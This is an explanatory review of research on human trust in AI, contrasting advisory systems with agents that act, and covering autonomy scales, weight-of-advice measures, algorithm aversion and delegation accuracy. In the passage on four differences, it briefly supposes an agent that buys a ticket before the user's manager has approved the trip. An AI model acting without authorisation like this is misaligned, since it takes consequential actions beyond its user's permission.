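# How trust in AI agents that act differs from trust in AI systems that advise

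## What separates an AI that advises from an AI that acts?

Most research on trust in AI concerns programs that recommend something, such as a diagnosis, a price or a job candidate, to a person who then decides. AI companies now also sell agents, which use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to browse the web, edit files, send emails and buy things for their users. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which activities people would hand to such agents, calls delegating a whole task "a different act from taking advice" and notes that in most earlier studies the human remained the decision maker.

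An AI system is advisory when it leaves both the decision and the action to the user. It is an acting agent when it takes the action itself, even if it has to wait for the user's approval. Suppose a traveller has to fly from Madrid to Oslo on a Thursday in March. An advisory system might list the eleven flights that fit, or recommend the 9:40 via Frankfurt and leave her to buy the ticket on the airline's site. An acting agent might buy the ticket once she presses a button, which is known as approval before action, or tell her that it will buy the ticket at noon unless she objects, which gives her a veto window. The model, the flight data and the preference for the 9:40 can be identical in all four cases.

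### Trust, reliance and calibration

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management paper, def 	ines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", a definition that most later work borrows. The trustor is willing to be vulnerable because they expect the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. The paper distinguishes trust from risk-taking, because a person can be willing to take a risk and never take it.

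*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applied the concept to machines, defining trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. It used a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude in this sequence, while reliance is the behaviour of following a recommendation or leaving a task to a system, whatever the person's attitude. A willingness would strictly be an intention, so the two definitions of trust differ slightly, but they are close enough to combine. Trust is then an attitude of willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does.

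Neither definition was written mainly with advice in mind. Lee and See define an "agent" as a person or automated system that actively interacts with the environment on someone's behalf. Their opening examples include an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not intervene as it flew the plane into a crash, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours with a faulty navigation system before running aground. Their concept of trust therefore fits a program that buys tickets at least as well as one that suggests them. It is less clear whether the evidence gathered since then applies to programs that act, because much of it comes from people weighing recommendations.

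A person's reliance on an agent can easily differ from their trust in it. The traveller may trust the booking agent completely and still buy the ticket by hand, because she has the airline's page open and giving the agent access to her card would take longer. Lee and See mention this kind of case, in which the effort of engaging the automation outweighs the benefit. Her colleague distrusts the agent but lets it book because company policy allows no other route. Anyone who inferred trust from a log of bookings would wrongly conclude that the colleague was the one who trusted the agent. Mayer and colleagues make a similar point about trust between people, noting that outside controls or a lack of alternatives can make someone cooperate with a party he does not trust.

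Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is on a given task. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's reliability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Suppose the agent books 98 of 100 simple return flights correctly, but only 70 of 100 trips that combine separate tickets with a night in between. A well-calibrated traveller hands over the simple trips and checks the complicated ones. Lee and See say trust has low resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. A traveller with low-resolution trust would trust the agent about equally on both kinds of trip. Overreliance is narrower. It means accepting an AI's output or action when it is wrong. Even the well-calibrated traveller will do that about twice in every hundred simple trips if she checks none of them.

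### From suggesting to executing

Long before language models, engineers rated machines by how much of a task they took over. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four stages that a machine might perform: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. For the flight, these are collecting the fares, ranking them by price and travel time, choosing the 9:40, and paying. The three argue that the right amount of automation can differ from stage to stage, so a program may collect all the fares but leave payment to the traveller.

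*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reproduces their ten-level scale for the stage of selecting an action. The flight example fits every level.

| Level | What the computer does | The flight to Oslo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The traveller searches and buys alone |
| 2 | Offers the full set of alternatives | It lists all eleven flights |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | It lists three |
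| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends the 9:40 |
| 5 | Executes the suggestion if the person approves | It buys after she presses the button |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then executes | It buys at noon unless she objects |
| 7 | Executes, then always informs the person | It buys and sends a confirmation |
| 8 | Executes, and informs the person only on request | It buys, and she has to ask |
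| 9 | Executes, and informs the person only if the program so determines | It buys, and a confirmation may or may not come |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It buys, and her objections have no effect |

Levels 4, 5 and 6 matter most here because the shift from advice to action happens across them in two steps. At level 4 the traveller buys the ticket herself, while at level 5 the program buys it if she approves. At level 6 the program buys it unless she objects, so if she forgets to respond, she ends up with a ticket she would not have had at level 5.

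In *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) tested the three levels with 40 drivers, using versions of one simulated car. The car, driving itself at 60 km/h, came up behind a queue moving at 20 km/h while traffic in the next lane flowed freely. At level 4, it advised the driver to take the wheel and overtake. At level 5, it offered to overtake if the driver pressed a button. At level 6, it announced that it would overtake in six seconds unless the driver pressed the button. If the driver did nothing, the car stayed behind the queue at levels 4 and 5 but changed lanes at level 6. Drivers trusted the level 5 car, which needed their approval, more than the level 6 car, which they could only veto, though both performed the same manoeuvre. Muslim and colleagues treat level 6 as the borderline between designs that leave final authority with the human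 and those that give it to the automation.

Who decides at level 5 is less clear than the scale suggests. Gawron summarises a five-level scheme from 1995 in which Endsley and Kiris describe approval as the system deciding and acting while the human concurs. Muslim and colleagues describe the system at level 5 as acting under a human directive. Either description can be true of the same button, depending on whether the person who presses it has looked at the alternatives.

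### A scale for language-model agents

The older scale grades one decision at a time, but a booking agent makes dozens, from the choice of airport to the baggage allowance. Newer schemes grade the whole job. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to run without the user's involvement, and names five levels after the role left to the user.

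As an operator, the traveller plans the trip and asks the agent for help with parts of it. As a collaborator, she shares the work and can take over at any point. As a consultant, she answers questions about her preferences and sends comments while the agent plans and acts, and she may be unable to take control. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it can't proceed without her, such as when it lacks a password or needs her consent for a consequential action. As an observer, she can only read the activity log and use an emergency switch.

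Approval therefore sits in the middle of the 2000 scale and one step from the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. The two are consistent because they use approval differently. At level 5 of the older scale, the person approves the decision in question, whereas Feng and colleagues' approver sees only the few actions that the agent refers to her, and the agent does everything else without asking. An agent might pick the airport, the fare class and the seat, then stop only at the payment page, and its maker could still truthfully advertise that it asks for approval. Feng and colleagues say it is an open question how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to refer. None of their five levels corresponds to the veto window.

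Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, notes that other schemes measure autonomy by how well the agent performs its tasks, or by the agent's role instead of the user's. Separating autonomy from capability helps in studying trust, because people might trust an acting agent more or less than an adviser simply because its model is better or worse. An experimenter can rule this out by holding the model fixed and varying only its permissions. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) takes this approach with an agent that writes messages. In one condition the agent always needs approval before it sends, in another it sends by default but holds back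 any message in which it detects sensitive information, and in a third it has full autonomy.

### Four differences

When an AI buys a traveller's ticket instead of recommending one, four things change for the traveller. Each is a reason to doubt that findings about trust in AI advice also apply to AI that acts.

When an AI acts, its user loses the decision checkpoint, the moment at which they could accept, change or reject a proposal before it took effect. Studies of advice measure whether people accept a recommendation at this point, or how far they move towards it (the "weight of advice"). With an acting agent, people choose earlier whether to hand over the task at all, before there is a specific proposal to assess. They do seem to treat this as a separate question. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 participants chose among three AI advisers,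 or none, for hypothetical tasks. Participants declined all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. This shows more reluctance to let an AI act, but the tasks were imaginary and the gap could have several causes.

She also starts to judge the agent by its outcomes. When it recommends a flight, she can compare the 9:40 with the alternatives. When it books one, she gets a confirmation email that looks the same whether the agent weighed eleven flights or took the first one it found. If it missed a cheaper direct flight, the email won't show that. This is called a silent error, a mistake that produces a correct-looking result and no warning. Many agents offer a trace, which records their steps, reasons and screenshots, but reading it uses up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

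An agent's errors take effect at once, whereas bad advice is harmless until somebody follows it. An agent that books a ticket for the wrong Thursday has already charged the user's card, and it may go on to book a hotel for the same wrong date. Acting also allows a kind of failure that advising does not. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) point out in *Assistant or Actor?* that the user of an acting agent has to judge both whether the output is correct and whether the agent should have acted at all. If the agent buys an excellent ticket before the user's manager has agreed to the trip, the purchase is unauthorised even though the ticket is fine.

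Responsibility is also less clear when an AI acts. A traveller who books a bad flight on an AI's advice has still chosen it herself. If an agent chose and paid for the flight, the blame could fall on her for delegating, on the developer, or on the airline whose page the agent misread. This could increase or decrease trust. She may delegate more readily if she wouldn't be blamed for a mistake, or refuse because she would have to answer for a choice she didn't make.

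These four changes do not always occur together. If the agent must get her approval before acting, she regains the checkpoint and much of her responsibility, but the agent can still type the wrong date after she has approved the right one. An experiment that compares pure advice with full autonomy makes all four changes at once, so it cannot by itself show which of them affected people's trust.

### Cases on the boundary

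Suppose the traveller buys whatever the AI recommends and never reads the reasons. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) would count this as delegation, since its definition covers adopting an AI's answer or letting its output stand without revision. That is a fair description of her behaviour. She relies on the AI completely, and if the recommendation is bad she is overrelying. But the system is still advisory, because she had a chance to check the recommendation before buying. She typed in the card number herself and might have noticed the wrong date on the payment page. It makes sense to classify systems by whether they give users this chance and to measure separately how often people take it. Otherwise the same program would count as an adviser or an agent depending on how attentive its user was.

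An agent that asks before every step still acts, because it does the clicking and paying, but the traveller sees almost everything before it happens. This leaves her with little vulnerability, so by the reasoning of Mayer and colleagues she could use the agent without trusting it much, just as people cooperate under supervision with those they distrust. Her willingness to use it is therefore weak evidence that she would let it work alone. Asking for approval also protects her only if she reads what she approves, and a booking with forty prompts invites what Feng and colleagues call "meaningless rubber stamping".

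A recommendation that executes by default is the hardest case to classify. "I will book the 9:40 at noon" looks much like advice, and a traveller at her desk can treat it that way. If she is on a train without a signal, the system buys the ticket without her. Because it can act without her approval, it belongs with the acting agents, but her chance to intervene depends on how long the veto window is and whether she is there to use it. Level 6 includes both a six-second window for a driver and a one-day window by email. How easily the action can be undone matters too. If a fare can be cancelled free of charge for a day, an agent that buys it immediately and then tells her, at level 7, leaves her more room to change her mind than one that gives her ten minutes to veto a non-refundable ticket.

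## What has research on advice-taking found about trust in AI?

Researchers have studied advice in two main ways. Some, mostly psychologists, ask people to estimate a number, give them advice and record how far they revise the estimate. Others study decision aids, such as software that flags suspicious scans, and count how often people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Both groups infer trust from reliance, so their conclusions depend heavily on how they measure reliance.

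### The judge-advisor experiment

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person (the judge) gives an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran a simple version with 202 people. Each participant looked at a photograph of a man and guessed his weight, which was 164 pounds. The next page gave an estimate of 163 pounds and attributed it either to an algorithm or to the participants in an earlier experiment. Everyone then guessed again, and an accurate final guess earned a place in a raffle for $10. Both groups saw the same number, so any difference between the groups had to come from the label.

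The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates 100, receives advice of 150 and settles on 120. She has moved 20 of the 50 points between her estimate and the advice, so her weight of advice is 20/50, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

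The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the judge says 148, hears 150 and ends at 160, her weight is 12/2, or 6. If she ends at 145, it is −1.5. Both changes count as large reactions to the adviser, though perhaps she just thought again. If her first estimate had been 150, the formula would divide by zero, even though hearing her own number back might have made her much surer of it. The formula also requires a first estimate and a piece of advice, which is a problem for studying agents that simply act.

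Researchers handle this in different ways. Logg and colleagues counted every weight above 1 as 1 and every weight below 0 as 0. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, allowed weights from −5 to 5. Their participants answered on a sliding scale of confidence, and some might reasonably end up more confident than the adviser after combining the advice with what they already knew.

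Different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. Ten judges with a mean of 0.4 may each have moved 40% of the way towards the advice, or four may have adopted it outright while six ignored it. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people seem to decide first whether to use the advice, and then how much to change their answer. In their four main tasks, between 34% and 54.5% of responses changed after advice. Whether the advice was labelled as AI or human affected the first decision, but people who changed an answer used both kinds of advice in much the same way.

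### Discounting advice

A person who receives advice from one randomly chosen person should usually average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, because averaging cancels part of both errors when the two people err in opposite directions. Logg and colleagues report from earlier research that people typically move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice, and that this makes them less accurate.

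People also give advice from algorithms less weight than it deserves, and the gap can be larger than with advice from a person. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one person out of a pool of 314, and others that it came from an algorithm that used the estimates of all 314. Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24, when 0.5 would have been best. They gave the algorithm's advice more weight, 0.34, but they should have given it a weight of 1 and dropped their own estimates altogether, because an average of 314 guesses is so much better than one person's guess.

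A judge may think well of an adviser and still give the advice a low weight because she trusts her own opinion more. Weight of advice measures how much she values the adviser's opinion relative to her own, so researchers studying trust in AI need a comparison, usually with the same advice labeled as coming from a human.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known finding on trust in algorithms comes from a different design. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to forecast how well MBA students had done, using data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. Another made 15 forecasts of its own and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their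 bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They had to choose before seeing any of those ten forecasts, which makes the choice closer to delegation than to weighing advice.

People who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than human forecasters. The humans made 15–29% more error than the model on the MBA task, and about twice as much error as the model in two later studies, where the task was to rank American states by airline passengers. Across all five studies, the 741 participants who saw both the model and a human make forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, though 83% of them had seen it do better. Even when Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at participants who had seen the model outperform the human, the drop in willingness to choose it remained statistically significant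 in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

People judged the model's mistakes differently from a human's. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among participants who had seen no results, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing a human's larger errors did not consistently lower confidence in the human. Participants believed the model was more likely than a person to get a forecast exactly right, whether or not they had seen it fail, so they did not choose the human for a better chance of a perfect forecast.

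*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same three researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Some of the reluctance to use algorithms may therefore be reluctance to hand over the decision, which a study of pure advice would not measure.

Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, which they named algorithm appreciation. In the weight-guessing experiment, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The gap was similar when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). The researchers also described the attraction experiment to 119 academics, most of them recruited through a mailing list for decision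 researchers, and asked them to predict the result. On average, the academics expected people to give human advice more weight, by 0.14.

The difference between the two designs explains most of the conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants had no record of the algorithm's mistakes. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who also had no such record either preferred the model or were indifferent. The same person can follow an algorithm readily at first and drop it after seeing it fail. *Algorithm Aversion* is about that loss of confidence, but Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers often cite the paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

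People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose forecast is the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone's past performance. They found that 88% of people preferred to stake their bonus on the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while 66% preferred it over their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own judgement, and that attachment seems stronger among professionals. Seventy people who worked in US national security gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople who had listened to it.

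People's preference for AI or human advice also depends on the task. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave more than 1,100 online workers identical advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. For dating a painting, recognising a city or guessing someone's income, people used the advice more often when it was labelled as AI. For spotting sarcasm, they used it more often when it was labelled as human. This matched their beliefs about who would do better, as about two thirds thought AI would beat the average person at dating paintings, while 80% thought the average person would beat AI at spotting sarcasm.

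This account has at least one exception, a 1999 experiment mentioned by Logg and colleagues in which people kept preferring an expert system's arguments even after seeing it err. How much a visible error puts people off probably depends on how obvious the error is and what else they could rely on.

### Right and wrong recommendations

A serious limitation of weight of advice is that it does not measure whether following the advice was a good idea. In the weight-guessing experiment, the advice was one pound off, so any move towards it improved the guess and overreliance was practically impossible. Research on decision aids measures whether people were right to follow the advice. Researchers use cases with known answers, include some that the AI gets wrong, and count four outcomes. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 scans with a program that labels each one healthy or diseased and gets 80 right.

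| | The program is right (80 scans) | The program is wrong (20 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor accepts | 72, appropriate reliance | 10, overreliance |
| The doctor rejects | 8, underreliance | 10, appropriate rejection |

The doctor accepts half of the program's mistakes, even though agreeing with it on 82 scans seems well calibrated for a program that is right 80% of the time. Researchers would miss this if they measured only how often she agreed with the program, or if they only asked her in a survey whether she trusted it.

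The table also shows when her review improves accuracy. She ends up right on 82 scans, the 72 correct calls she accepted and the 10 wrong ones she overturned, while the program alone would have been right on 80. With two possible answers, a person improves on the AI only if she overturns more wrong calls than right ones, and here she overturned 10 wrong and 8 right. If she had overturned only 5 of the wrong calls, the pair would have been right on 77 scans, fewer than the program alone.

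Agreeing with an AI doesn't always mean relying on it, either. If the doctor would have called a scan healthy anyway, the program changed nothing. Some researchers therefore record a first answer here too, before showing the AI's advice, and count only the cases in which the AI disagrees with that answer.

### What happens to accuracy when people and AI work together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. This allowed them to make two comparisons, which gave opposite results.

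The AI usually helped the person. On average, the human-AI combinations did better than humans working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human alone or the AI alone, whichever was better in that experiment.

When humans outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed humans, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. By the arithmetic of the doctor's table, people overturned about four more of the AI's correct calls than of its wrong ones per hundred reviews. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the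 AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

Humans made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so this is largely a meta-analysis of advice. It suggests that having a person review a decision is only as useful as that person's judgement. If the pattern holds, the case for having someone check each answer weakens as AI becomes better than people at more tasks, at least where accuracy is the only concern. Two popular remedies, showing the AI's confidence and explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

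Results varied widely around these averages. Tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks in which they created something, such as text or images, showed a gain of 0.19 that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the losses to both overreliance and underreliance, but a final score cannot show which one occurred. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, objects that such experiments give people little chance to learn how to work with the AI. Someone who is new to a program and never finds out when it was wrong is unlikely to know when to overrule it.

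### Enterprise and personal AI advisers

People now often have more than one AI to ask. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants in a university course play city managers who forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. After making a first forecast, participants saw advice labeled as coming from the city's "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" like the assistants people use at home, or a human expert. The researchers wrote all the advice in advance, so the experiment measures reactions to labels and numbers rather than to a live AI.

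When both AIs gave advice, the final forecast was best described as a weighted average of the participant's own first forecast (35%), the enterprise AI's forecast (37%) and the personal AI's forecast (28%). A participant who first forecast 400, then received forecasts of 500 from the enterprise AI and 600 from the personal AI, would end up at about 493.

It is much harder to say which adviser participants trusted most when they heard from only one, because the ranking depends on the calculation. Liu and Sinchaisri fitted a single weight to all rounds with a given adviser, which gave 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for each of the others. But when they calculated a weight of advice for each round and averaged those, the enterprise AI came last with 0.38, behind the personal AI with 0.41 and the human expert with 0.44.

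This is because each round counts towards the fitted weight in proportion to the square of the gap between the first forecast and the advice. If a participant ignores advice that is 10 units away in one round and moves 80% of the way towards advice that is 100 units away in the next, her average weight is 0.4, but her fitted weight is about 0.79, because the second round counts a hundred times as much. Both figures are correct. The experiment does not support a ranking of the sources under either method, because the differences between them were small relative to the uncertainty and each source came with different tasks.

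A later part of the game separated trust in advice from the effort of getting it. Participants could see the personal AI's recommendation only if they typed a code within a time limit. With a four-character code, they obtained it in 51% of rounds. With a ten-character code and eight seconds to type it, they tried in 42% of rounds but obtained it in only 20%. Anyone who looked only at whose advice participants used in the final forecast would have mistaken these failed attempts for distrust.

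### Assistants that are consistently wrong

The experiments so far used numbers or brief recommendations, whereas a chatbot can argue for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions, discussed them with a language model, and then answered again. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers told the model which one to defend. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always defended the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always defended the wrong answer. In the fifth, the assistant disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant changed it.

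In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those with the helpful assistant adopted its answer, as did 61% of those whose assistant had been wrong all four previous times. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the rates were almost the same, at 90% for the helpful assistant and 89% for the unhelpful one. These figures are high partly because the fifth question was one each participant had felt unsure about, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

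The third experiment, with 420 students, ruled out that excuse. The fifth question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, 48% of those with the unhelpful assistant gave up their correct answer, as did 38% of those with the helpful one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With feedback, 21% gave in to the unhelpful assistant and 67% to the helpful one.

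Jones and colleagues reasonably present the last pair of numbers as evidence that people learn whom to trust, but everyone in that comparison who followed the assistant was overrelying on it. Participants had correctly learned that the helpful assistant was reliable, which made them more likely to follow its advice the first time it was wrong. Trust that matches an adviser's track record helps people choose between advisers, but it doesn't help them identify which of a good adviser's answers are wrong.

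Participants had some ability to judge individual answers. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, participants who received no feedback changed their minds 81% of the time when the assistant was right and they were wrong, and 48% of the time when it was wrong and they were right. Other participants saw only a one-line message stating the supposed answer. They followed 25% of the correct messages and 32% of the incorrect ones, showing no ability to tell them apart. Conversation therefore made people better at telling right from wrong advice, but it also made them accept more of the wrong advice.

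In the fourth experiment, online participants, who received feedback, talked to either a language model or a human adviser. Across all conversations, they ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was the model and 65% of the time when it was a human. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the model recognised it as an AI.

These results fit the earlier pattern of high initial reliance that falls after visible errors, though the fall was far from complete. In the second experiment, where nobody saw the correct answers, people followed the unhelpful assistant as much as the helpful one, even though they rated it as wrong more often.

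## Can measures of advice-taking be applied when there is no advice to weigh?

Weight of advice can't be calculated without a first estimate and a piece of advice, and when an agent acts there is usually only one number, the one it acted on. For example, a café manager orders croissants every evening for the next day. With an advisory system, she guesses 80, the program recommends 100 and she orders 88, which gives a weight of 0.4. With an acting agent, the program orders 100 from the bakery without consulting her, so she makes no first estimate, sees no recommendation and has no chance to choose a different number.

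The nearest equivalent to the weight of advice is 0 if the manager places the orders herself and 1 if the agent places them. She chooses once for a whole run of orders, before knowing what any of them will be. Two managers who would have given the program's advice weights of 0.4 and 0.9 might both switch the agent on, and a researcher would then count them as equally trusting.

Weight of advice can't describe advice from oneself, so Logg and colleagues counted choices instead in an experiment where people staked a bonus on either an algorithm's estimate or their own. They also argue that the two measures capture somewhat different things, since people can endorse an adviser and then fail to act on the advice.

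Measures that count how often people side with an AI that disagrees with them also need each person's first answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that reliance in this sense is undefined when the two agree. It is also undefined when the person has no view. A researcher could ask the café manager to write down a private guess every evening, but she would then be doing the work she had just handed over. Her guess would also reveal nothing about her reliance unless she could still change the order.

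If a user can correct the agent's number, her correction is a final estimate, but she saw the agent's number before forming her own. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, found that people who saw advice first adjusted away from it, and ended up close to it less often than people who had made their own estimate beforehand. So the size of her corrections can't be converted into a weight of advice and compared with the usual figures, which come from people who made their own estimate first.

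### What delegation does to accuracy

Suppose the manager's guesses and the AI's are both right on average, and their errors are independent. Her errors have a standard deviation of σh and the AI's of σa. If she gives the AI's number a weight of w, her final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the AI's. The variances of independent errors add once the weights are squared:

error variance = (1 − w)²σh² + w²σa²

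Suppose her typical error without advice, σh, is 10 croissants and the AI's, σa, is 5. If she gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.4, the variance is 0.36 × 100 + 0.16 × 25 = 40, so her typical error is √40, or about 6.3 croissants. If she delegates, the typical error is 5. The best possible weight on the advice is σh²/(σh² + σa²), here 100/125 or 0.8, which reduces the error to about 4.5.

Delegation therefore leaves her half a croissant worse off than perfect use of the advice would, but 1.3 croissants better off than the use she would probably have made of it. It discards the information in her own guess, but also prevents her from giving that guess too much weight.

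Delegation beats a weight of w when σa² is smaller than the variance above. Moving the σa² terms to one side gives σa²(1 − w²) < (1 − w)²σh², and dividing both sides by (1 − w) and rearranging gives

σa²/σh² < (1 − w)/(1 + w)

At a weight of 0.4, the right-hand side is about 0.43, so delegating gives a better result if the AI's typical error is less than about 65% of hers. At a weight of 0.8, the AI's typical error must be less than a third of hers. The better someone is at using advice, the more accurate an agent has to be for delegation to improve the result.

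The manager can find the best weight only if she knows how good she is. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out what happens when a judge misperceives the ratio of the two error variances. In one of their cases, the judge overestimates her relative ability by a factor of three. With the croissant figures, a manager who did this would give the AI a weight of 0.57 and have a typical error of 5.2, slightly more than if she had delegated.

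People also often give advice a weight of 0 or 1 when they are free to choose one in between. Bednarik and Schultze cite four earlier experiments in which judges kept their own estimate or adopted the adviser's outright in close to half of cases. But those judges had seen both numbers and could check one against the other. Yaniv found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their initial opinion. If a software fault produced a recommendation of 1,000 croissants, a manager with 80 in mind would ignore it, but the acting agent would order them. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes the same weight every day.

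It also assumes that the manager's and the AI's errors are independent. They may not be, since both may rely on last week's sales and overlook a street festival. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance gains a third term, 2w(1 − w)ρσhσa. The table gives the typical error in croissants.

| Weight on the AI's number | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (she orders alone) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
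| 0.4 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 (the agent orders) | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, so delegation loses no accuracy. This happens whenever ρ equals σa/σh. Above that point the best weight is greater than 1, which means she should move past the AI's number, away from her own. A person's estimate is worth including only if its errors differ from the AI's, and someone who works from the same data as the AI may have little to add.

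### Delegating in part

It is possible to object that delegation doesn't have to be all or nothing. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models an organisation that blends an AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated reference process:

executed action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

If the AI recommends holding 60% of a fund in shares, the reference process recommends 40% and α is 0.25, the organisation holds 45%. The organisation can raise α as it gathers evidence that the AI is reliable. Algebraically, α is a weight of advice with the reference replacing the first estimate, so the variance formula applies and the errors in the two recommendations can again cancel.

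This works well for some tasks. The café manager could blend the agent's order with last Tuesday's sales without making her own estimate. But the method requires the action to be a quantity, and it needs a reference value every time. A choice between flight routes, for example, can't be blended. Also, the organisation sets α, so α describes a policy, which may not match how much anyone there trusts the AI.

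Outside such cases, people usually split the work by task or by type of action, as with the message-writing agent that sends everything except what it flags as sensitive. Splitting does not average out errors, because each order has the full error of whoever placed it. If the manager lets the agent place 40% of the orders, chosen at random, the average variance is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 100 = 70, a typical error of 8.4 croissants, compared with 6.3 if she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.4 on every order. She can do better than a random split by placing the orders herself on days when she knows something the AI doesn't, such as the day of the festival. She must then predict where the agent will be weak before it has produced anything, which is a different skill from judging an answer in front of her.

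A person can also delegate and keep the right to override. In the pricing experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, delegation rates ranged from 45% to 86%, and participants delegated significantly more when they could override the algorithm. A score of 0 or 1 would not distinguish participants who gave up control from those who kept some.

### Which advice findings should still hold?

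A finding about advice should carry over to acting agents if its mechanism doesn't depend on people making a first estimate or seeing a recommendation. This criterion yields predictions, and only experiments that vary whether the same AI advises or acts can test them.

Underweighting seems to depend heavily on having an estimate of one's own. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even with identical feedback about past accuracy. A manager who delegates without making an estimate has none to overweight. Yet some preference for oneself exists before there is any estimate. In Logg and colleagues' bonus experiment, participants chose between themselves and the algorithm before they had estimated anything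 or even seen the data. They rated their confidence in the algorithm at 3.72 and in themselves at 2.86, and a third still chose themselves. When people can delegate a task, the preference should therefore show up as a refusal to delegate rather than as underweighting. People who refuse would lose a lot of accuracy and people who delegate would lose none, whereas with advice everyone loses a little on every order.

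Aversion after an error should carry over best to agents that act, because Dietvorst and colleagues measured it with a choice that already resembled delegation. Their analysis traced the effect to lost confidence in the model. People can lose confidence without receiving a recommendation, but they have to see an error. The café manager sees the unsold croissants, while a traveller never learns that her agent missed a cheaper flight. If this explanation is right, people will abandon agents that make small, obvious mistakes and keep using agents that make larger ones they don't notice.

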